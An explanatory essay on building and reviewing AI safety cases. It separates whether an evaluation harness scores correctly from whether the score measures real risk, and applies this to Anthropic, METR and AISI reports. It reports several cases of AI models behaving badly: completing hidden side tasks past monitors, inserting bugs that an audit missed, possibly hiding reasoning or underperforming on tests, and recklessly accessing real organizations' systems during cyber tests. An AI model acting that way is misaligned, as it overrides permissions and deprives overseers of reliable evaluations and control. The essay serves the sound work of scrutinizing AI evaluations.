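A second leg of a different kind can add more confidence. In another example, a testing leg gives 81% and a proof leg gives 90%. Together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are independent.

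Bloomfield and Littlewood do not find independence believable. If engineers discover that their tests did not represent real use, they have probably misunderstood the system in other ways too, and may have made the same mistake in the specification behind the proof. Using different people does not always help. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, which found that physicists around the world had been overconfident about how accurate their measurements were.

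Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examine this dependence in more detail. They consider the claim that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand demands. The first leg of the argument is a verification that the program matches its specification, and the second is a long series of tests without a failure. The specification may be wrong, and so may the oracle that judges the tests. They pessimistically assume that every program passes verification if the specification is wrong, and that a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

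In one favorable case, each leg of the argument alone leaves 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%. The benefit of combining them depends heavily on whether the specification and the test oracle are wrong together. In another case, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the program passes both verification and 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt is about 0.02% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8% if the oracle is always wrong when the specification is wrong.

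Good results can also reduce confidence. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence in the system from 99.6% to 66.8%. Such a long run suggests that the oracle is missing failures, and the probability that the oracle is wrong rises from 0.6% to 47%. If the oracle is wrong, the specification is more likely to be wrong too, which makes a worse program more likely.

In another example, testing alone gives 99.96% confidence, but adding a successful verification lowers this to 96.7%. With the numbers chosen, a program always passes verification against a wrong specification but has less than a 1% chance of passing against a correct one, so passing is a sign that the specification is wrong.

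Littlewood and Wright found these cases by computer search. They admit that some of the inputs look unrealistic and that their pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They do not say how often it occurs when experts judge real systems. The cases show only that a favorable result does not always raise confidence.

A developer who runs two collections of hacking puzzles faces the same problem of shared mistakes. Both collections may test only attacks that exploit software weaknesses. If novices get in by tricking employees into revealing passwords, both tests miss the danger for the same reason. Using different authors, graders and target machines would not make the two tests independent.

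When evidence about the harness and evidence about validity concern the same evaluation, the argument needs both, and it fails if either claim fails. They don't count as two legs, because each leg must be able to support the claim by itself. If the expert withdraws the opinion that the 40 tasks look realistic, the regraded transcripts still show that the model solved 6 tasks, but they give no reason to think that it would be of little help to a novice.

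Bloomfield and Rushby use different rules for legs and links. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%. Either could support the claim alone, so if they are independent, the doubts multiply:

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which gives 99.5% confidence

For links, the confidences multiply. For the argument that a developer could take a model offline within a week of a new kind of attack, Barrett and colleagues put their confidence in detection, updating the safety case and removal at 48%, 81% and 56%. Nobody can respond to an attack that nobody has detected, so Bloomfield and Rushby calculate

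0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 22%

In the cyber evaluation, where v = 0.99 and c = 0.60, a developer who treated the two claims as legs would report 99.6% confidence instead of 59.4%.

The harness claim can itself be supported by separate arguments. Tests with known answers and a hand count of the transcripts can each reveal a faulty grader, so together they may justify a very high v. But extra checks help only if they can find faults the others would miss. Bloomfield and Rushby note that when one argument removes only doubts that another has already removed, the two together are worth no more than the better one alone.

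### What can compensate for weak validity

A second evaluation can help if its weaknesses differ from the first's, as they would if experts rated the model's advice to novices. Suppose it is no better than the first, with v = 0.90, c = 0.60 and the same chances of a reassuring result. If the two evaluations are independent and both give reassuring results, the chance of danger falls to 7.0%. Adding a second mediocre evaluation would therefore lower the chance of danger much more than perfecting the first harness, which leaves it at 13.5%.

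The benefit disappears if the second evaluation repeats the first one's mistake. Suppose both use the same threat model, so they are either both valid or both invalid, and they always give the same result when invalid. Two reassuring results then leave a 13.5% chance of danger, which is no better than you would get by perfecting the first evaluation's harness.

The developer needs evidence that the two evaluations really differ. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this as a side-claim and multiply the combined confidence by the confidence in that side-claim. In their example of unreachable code, 90% confidence that the two methods are different enough reduces the combined figure from 99.5% to about 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. It would be odd for an extra supporting analysis to make the claim less credible, so a developer might reasonably rely on the testing alone. But the example shows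 how much of the benefit depends on the two methods being different.

A stricter threshold can compensate for doubt about the score at which models become dangerous. Suppose half of the 0.40 doubt about validity comes from the possibility that models become dangerous at 5 solved tasks instead of 10. If the developer requires a score below 5, c rises to 0.80. With v still at 0.90, a model that passes has about a 10% chance of being dangerous, assuming that harmless models pass as often as before. The developer's own model scored 6, so it would fail. The stricter threshold doesn't reduce the other half of the doubt, which is that the tasks may be irrelevant.

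The developer can also narrow the claim, for example to cover only help with finding and exploiting software weaknesses, which most of the tasks test directly. That raises confidence in the claim, but the risk it leaves out still needs its own argument or safeguards.

All three remedies burden the developer more than another check of the harness would. The second evaluation needs experts and novices, the stricter threshold would block this release, and the narrower claim leaves the developer with more to argue. A developer under pressure to release the model therefore has a reason to keep checking the harness instead.

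### Whether strong validity can rescue a faulty harness

The two claims are interchangeable in the calculation. With v = 0.60 and c = 0.90, the chance of danger after a low score is again 15.2%. Even with perfectly valid tasks it would be 13.5%, because excellent evidence that a correct count would be informative does not help a reviewer whose count is wrong.

Strong validity evidence can make up for a faulty harness if it was gathered with that harness. Suppose five of the 40 tasks can't be completed because their target machines never work. The developer runs a trial with several models, compares their reported scores with how much they help novices, and sets the threshold from the results. No model in the trial could score on those five tasks, so the threshold already allows for the fault. The developer has in effect validated the faulty harness's score, and should rewrite the specification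 to say that only 35 tasks can count.

This works only if the fault affects a new model in the same way as the models in the trial. The newline bug doesn't meet this condition, because it penalizes only models that end their answers with a newline. If none of the models in the trial did so, a threshold based on their scores would not account for the penalty to a new model that does so on five tasks.

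A known error rate helps too, although finding it requires auditing the harness. Suppose an audit shows that the grader rejects one correct flag in five at random. A reported score of 6 then suggests that the model solved about 7 or 8 tasks, which is still below 10. But a model that solved exactly 10 would score 6 or less about 12% of the time, so the developer would do better to fix the grader and regrade the transcripts.

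Work on the specification can also prevent faults in the harness. Bloomfield and Rushby model a program whose test oracle is derived from a specification. In their example, an incorrect program has a 33% chance of passing the tests. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test against, the chance falls to 13%, because they are more likely to build a correct oracle. The probabilities are invented, but the mechanism applies to the cyber evaluation. A specification that lists every acceptable form of a flag makes the newline bug less likely, but it doesn't make the tasks more relevant to real attacks.

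### How reviewers can miss the gap

The amount of evidence can cause masking even when no one intends to deceive. In the overlong safety cases that Hawkins and colleagues criticize, even missing elements can go unnoticed. The cyber developer could easily produce sixty pages on the harness, with code reviews, version records and three regradings, and one page on the choice of tasks. Every page could be accurate and relevant, and a reviewer who skims the document would still think the whole case was thoroughly supported. A pooled count of resolved doubts or an average of the two confidences gives the same impression.

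The word "validated" can also mislead, because people use it for both claims. A software engineer may call an evaluation validated when the reference solutions pass and wrong answers fail, while a psychologist would expect evidence of construct validity. If the developer writes that "the evaluation was independently validated", a release committee may think someone has checked how the score relates to real attacks, when the reviewers only regraded transcripts. It is clearer to write that three reviewers confirmed the score and one expert considered the tasks realistic.

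Extra decimal places make a result look better understood than it is. Six solved tasks out of 40 is 15%, and writing 15.0% adds no information. Repeated runs have a similar effect. If the developer runs the 40 tasks a hundred times and reports an average of 6.02 with a narrow margin of error, the margin describes how consistently the model performs on these tasks but leaves out the uncertainty from having chosen these 40. If they are a random sample from a large pool, a single result of 6 out of 40 is compatible with solving anywhere from about 6% to 30% of the pool, and a hundred runs on the same tasks would still tell the developer little about the others. Both margins describe the model's performance on tasks and provide no information about novices.

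Numbers that come from a formal method may be especially persuasive. Graydon and Holloway warn that the "seductive appearance of computational rigor" may lead people to trust calculations that they should not. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example. Engineers had serious concerns about how its rubber seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. Replacing 0.60 with "moderate confidence" would not solve the problem, because words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba interpreted "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the invasion's failure. In earlier work, they argue that no single measurement can express confidence.

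These warnings come from engineers' experience and past accidents. They do not establish how often extra evidence about a harness misleads the reviewers of an AI safety case, or by how much. Researchers could measure this by giving two groups of reviewers the same cyber safety case, with the same single expert opinion about the tasks. One group would get a two-page summary of the harness checks, and the other would get the summary and all sixty pages behind it. Both groups would estimate the chance that the model is dangerous and list the weaknesses they found.

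The Bayesian example gives a rough standard for judging the results. Even if the longer document raised reviewers' confidence in the harness from 90% to 100%, their estimate of the danger should fall by less than two percentage points. A drop from 15% to 5% would suggest masking, especially if fewer reviewers of the longer document questioned the choice of tasks.

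## Reviewing a case that a developer has submitted

Whatever such an experiment would find, a reviewer can guard against masking by sorting the evidence before judging any of it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Find every conclusion that rests on a score. Start from the release decision and work down, looking for statements about what the model cannot or would not do.
2. Write out the harness claim and the validity claim behind each conclusion. If the case states neither, draft both and ask the developer to confirm the wording.
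3. Assign each piece of evidence to one claim. Some activities, such as rereading transcripts, produce evidence for both, so list their findings separately.
4. Mark the places where a claim has no evidence.
5. Cross out all the harness evidence and ask what still supports validity.
6. Report a judgement on each claim, never one blended figure.

For the invented cyber evaluation, the reviewer could write:

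> The claim that the harness is correct is well supported, because three people regraded all 40 transcripts and counted 6 solved tasks. The claim that the score measures the risk rests on one expert's opinion, and nobody has watched a novice use the model. The case does not justify release without safeguards.

### Anthropic's April 2026 risk update

Published documents are harder to sort. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers whether Claude Mythos Preview might cause serious harm through its own misaligned actions, for example by undermining safety research inside Anthropic. The company uses the model heavily and has released it to a limited group of customers. The update argues that the model is unlikely to attempt such actions and that monitoring would probably catch most attempts. It concludes that the risk is very low, but higher than for earlier models.

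Anthropic accepts that the model may be able to perform all the tasks these actions would require, but still relies on the model being bad at doing them secretly. Much of the evidence for this comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. In transcripts with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time.

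The harness claim is that the software counted these successes the way the test defines them. The validity claim is that a model scoring this low could not reliably hide harmful work inside Anthropic. The table sorts the evidence for this conclusion and two others.

| Conclusion | Harness evidence | Validity evidence | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could not reliably hide harmful work. | None in the discussion of secret keeping | Tuned prompts, a variant that refuses less, and a second benchmark closer to internal work | A check of the scoring, and a test where the secret is not in the prompt |
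| The alignment audit would have found dangerous goals. | Tens of hours of reading transcripts, some of them chosen at random | Data from real internal use, and exercises with deliberately misaligned models | The number of transcripts read and errors found |
| Monitors would catch most harmful actions. | A note that one set of results came from a slightly different monitor | Three weeks of attacks by a member of METR's staff | A test of the whole system with transcripts written to evade it |

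The first row shows that the harness claim can be the one that lacks evidence. Anthropic refers readers to a separate system card for details of its tests, so a reviewer should read that card before concluding that nobody checked the scoring.

The validity evidence for that row is also limited. A secret given in the prompt may be harder for the model to keep than one it learned in training. The score could then understate the model's ability, which is the dangerous kind of error. Anthropic acknowledges this, calls its tests "not perfect proxies" for the tasks that matter, and says it cannot rule out deliberate underperformance.

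After step 5, the best remaining support for the audit is the data from real internal use, because it doesn't come from tests that the model could recognize. But that data also counts against the test suite, because Anthropic reports that the most worrying behavior of early versions was found during complex internal work, not in its evaluations.

The exercises with misaligned models test the audit more directly. In the latest one, Anthropic trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behavior, although audits had succeeded in all three earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring did detect it, which supports having two lines of defense. But Anthropic had not trained the model to hide what it was doing, and a more secretive model might have evaded both the audit and the monitoring.

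In about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a software error let the code that computes rewards see the model's private reasoning. This error counts against validity because the model may have learned to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which would make the audit and the monitors less informative. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected the model. A reviewer could easily mistake it for a harness fault, but it happened in training, and every evaluation could still have run exactly as specified afterwards.

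A fair reviewer would rate the support for the audit's harness as moderate, pending the missing counts. They would rate the validity evidence as moderate for misaligned goals that affect most of what the model does, and weak for harmful behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. Anthropic draws a similar distinction.

### What outside reviewers disputed

METR had reviewed Anthropic's report on the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about whether the alignment assessment was sensitive enough to detect misalignment. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed. It also said it was more confident because the model had been in public use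 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have that evidence.

METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) finds that the report does not adequately support this conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objects to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cites its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Recounting the responses would not resolve these objections, which are about what the survey can show. This review also covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

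The closest outside comparison for Mythos Preview itself comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found no spontaneous attempts by the model to sabotage safety research. AISI considers this insufficient to conclude that models will never do so in real conditions, because it tested few scenarios and every model it tested could reliably tell them from real use when asked. Mythos Preview also seems to recognize tests without being asked. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that, according to interpretability tools, the model suspected a test in about 29% of behavioral transcripts without writing this down.

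In Anthropic's defense, it examined this problem by suppressing the model's internal signals of being tested and repeating the evaluations. The model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic also disclosed most of the weaknesses described here and claimed only moderate confidence that the model would not attempt the harmful actions. AISI, which has no product to release, has not solved the problem of test awareness either.

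### How much a clean result can prove

Even if both claims hold, a clean result may be weak evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much it can change the odds that a model is acceptable. Suppose an unacceptable model gives harmful answers at rate p, and an acceptable one at half that rate. If n independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds in favor of "acceptable" rise by a factor of

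[(1 − p/2) ÷ (1 − p)]^n

| Rate p | Factor from 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 46,049 |

A benchmark of ordinary size can therefore provide evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical limit. For failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test of that size with no failures would not double the odds. Prompts that share a template provide less information. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones.

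Kaur also argues that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure, but the 1% case given as an example is misleading. A 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, and half that rate would produce two or three, so a single harmful answer also favors the lower rate. A clean result and a single failure favor different rates only when the higher rate, p, is below about 0.27%.

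Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign multiplies the odds that the tested model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor is only 1.5. A reviewer therefore needs both success rates. Measuring the rate for dangerous models requires a *positive control*, a model that the evaluators already know to be dangerous.

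Anthropic's misaligned models are controls of this kind. In one study, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to undermine the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. These results are encouraging, but with so few models, they are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% and a false alarm rate as high as 78%.

A positive control, meaning a model known to be dangerous, tests both claims at once. If it gets a reassuring score, either the harness or the measure is at fault. For the cyber evaluation, the control would have to be a model that greatly helped novices in a trial. A model that is only good at hacking puzzles would test the harness, but not whether the puzzles measure the risk.

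Kaur's formula assumes that the prompts represent real use. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the two, a clean test sets no upper limit on harm in deployment. Even moderate doubt about that link can sharply reduce the factor. For the 520 clean prompts at a rate of 1%, it falls from 13.7 to 1.2 if there is a 40% chance that the prompts are irrelevant and any model would pass an irrelevant test half the time. This happens because even an acceptable model would be unlikely to pass a relevant test (about 7%), so a clean result suggests that the test was irrelevant.

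Much of what Kaur wants developers to publish is simple, such as exact counts and the unit being counted. The model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, shows why the unit matters. It reports harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, but the model answered each prompt five times. Users receive individual answers, but readers of the card cannot work out what share of the 1,640 answers was harmful.

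### Tracing which runs used a faulty setup

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner had been connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said otherwise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that found three incidents in which models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. The company judged these "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure.

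The harness was certainly at fault, but that only partly explains the incidents. By September, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned with a bias toward continuing their task. Its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. This omission is a validity gap that isolating the test machines would not have closed. None of the incidents involved Mythos Preview, so they do not refute the April update, but they are a reason to give less weight to a clean audit by the same company.

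The first review had also missed some of the affected runs. Anthropic had used an AI search to find runs with possible internet access, and noticed the missing runs in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

A record of each run's actual network access would have made the affected runs much easier to find. A commentary in SC Media recommends recording the network policy in force and the permitted targets for every run, along with the usual versions and settings. It also recommends giving customers a contractual right to ask which of their past runs used a setup that later proved faulty.

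A reviewer needs this information to know which scores to distrust, and cannot assume that the error overstated the risk. Internet access may raise a model's score by helping it find answers, or lower the score by leading it to waste time on the wrong target. Reviewers should also check whether different developers used the same testing company. According to SC Media, one such company, Irregular, found that a single underlying fault caused the problems its customers had publicly disclosed, so agreement between two of those customers' results would have been weaker evidence than it seemed.

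### What reopens each claim

Software changes mainly affect the harness claim, while changes in the world mainly affect validity. Some events affect both, as the following cases from the cyber evaluation show.

| Event | Harness claim | Validity claim |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody fixes the grader. | Regrade all stored transcripts. | Reopen it if the developer set the threshold using the old grader's scores. |
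| A target machine turns out to be broken. | Repair it and run the task again. | No change |
| The developer rewrites the specification to match the code. | The mismatch disappears. | Reopen it, because the score now has a different meaning. |
| The developer trains a new version of the model. | Run all the tasks and read the transcripts again. | Check that the evidence still applies to this model. |
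| The product gains a tool that scans networks. | No change | Reopen it, because novices may now get more help. |
| Experienced criminals gain access. | No change | Write a new claim, because the old one covers only novices. |
| A new kind of attack becomes common. | No change | Check whether the tasks cover it. |

The third row resembles a correction that Anthropic (2026) made in June to its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a change to how one benchmark was graded, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include the change. Anthropic corrected the description, which makes the record accurate. Anyone who relied on the benchmark should still check that the older grading rule supports their conclusion.

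Anthropic's April update identifies similar triggers for rechecking validity. The misaligned model that its audit missed would have been harmless under the company's usual way of working, but a new tool or scaffold could have set off its behavior. Anthropic also expects to repeat its analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the risk. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses a later report that covers two internal models, one somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

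The safety case should list these triggers in advance and name somebody to watch for each, because not all of them can be detected automatically. Engineers can set up automatic checks of the record of code changes, but they have no such record of the new uses criminals find for an old model.

### What outside auditors can see

Outside auditors will soon have a larger role. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

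CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on December 3 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

The accord's wording is closer to the harness claim than to the validity claim. Under the accord, outside auditors will assess whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could confirm that a monitor flags everything its specification lists without checking whether the list includes the actions that matter. The phrase could also be read more broadly, because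 the controls are partly intended to stop models from hacking. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or single testing method, so each company and its auditor may interpret the phrase differently.

Short deadlines also make it easier to check the harness than to check whether the score measures the risk. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra before release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, independent evaluations often need at least 20. In four days, an auditor of the cyber evaluation could regrade all 40 transcripts and run the reference solutions, but could not recruit 470 people for a trial with novices. The audit report could then be accurate and independent but cover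 only the claim that the code is correct.

More access would help reviewers. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. They could read the harness code and the live settings. If the company allowed it, they could also examine evidence on validity that outsiders rarely see, such as how the developer chose a threshold, which tests it dropped and how the model behaves in daily work. But Accenture has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools, which gives the firm a reason to avoid unwelcome findings.

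The standards due in January could address part of this problem by requiring auditors to report separately on whether each control works as designed and whether the design addresses the risk. An auditor who lacked the time or access to examine the second question should leave that part of the report visibly blank.
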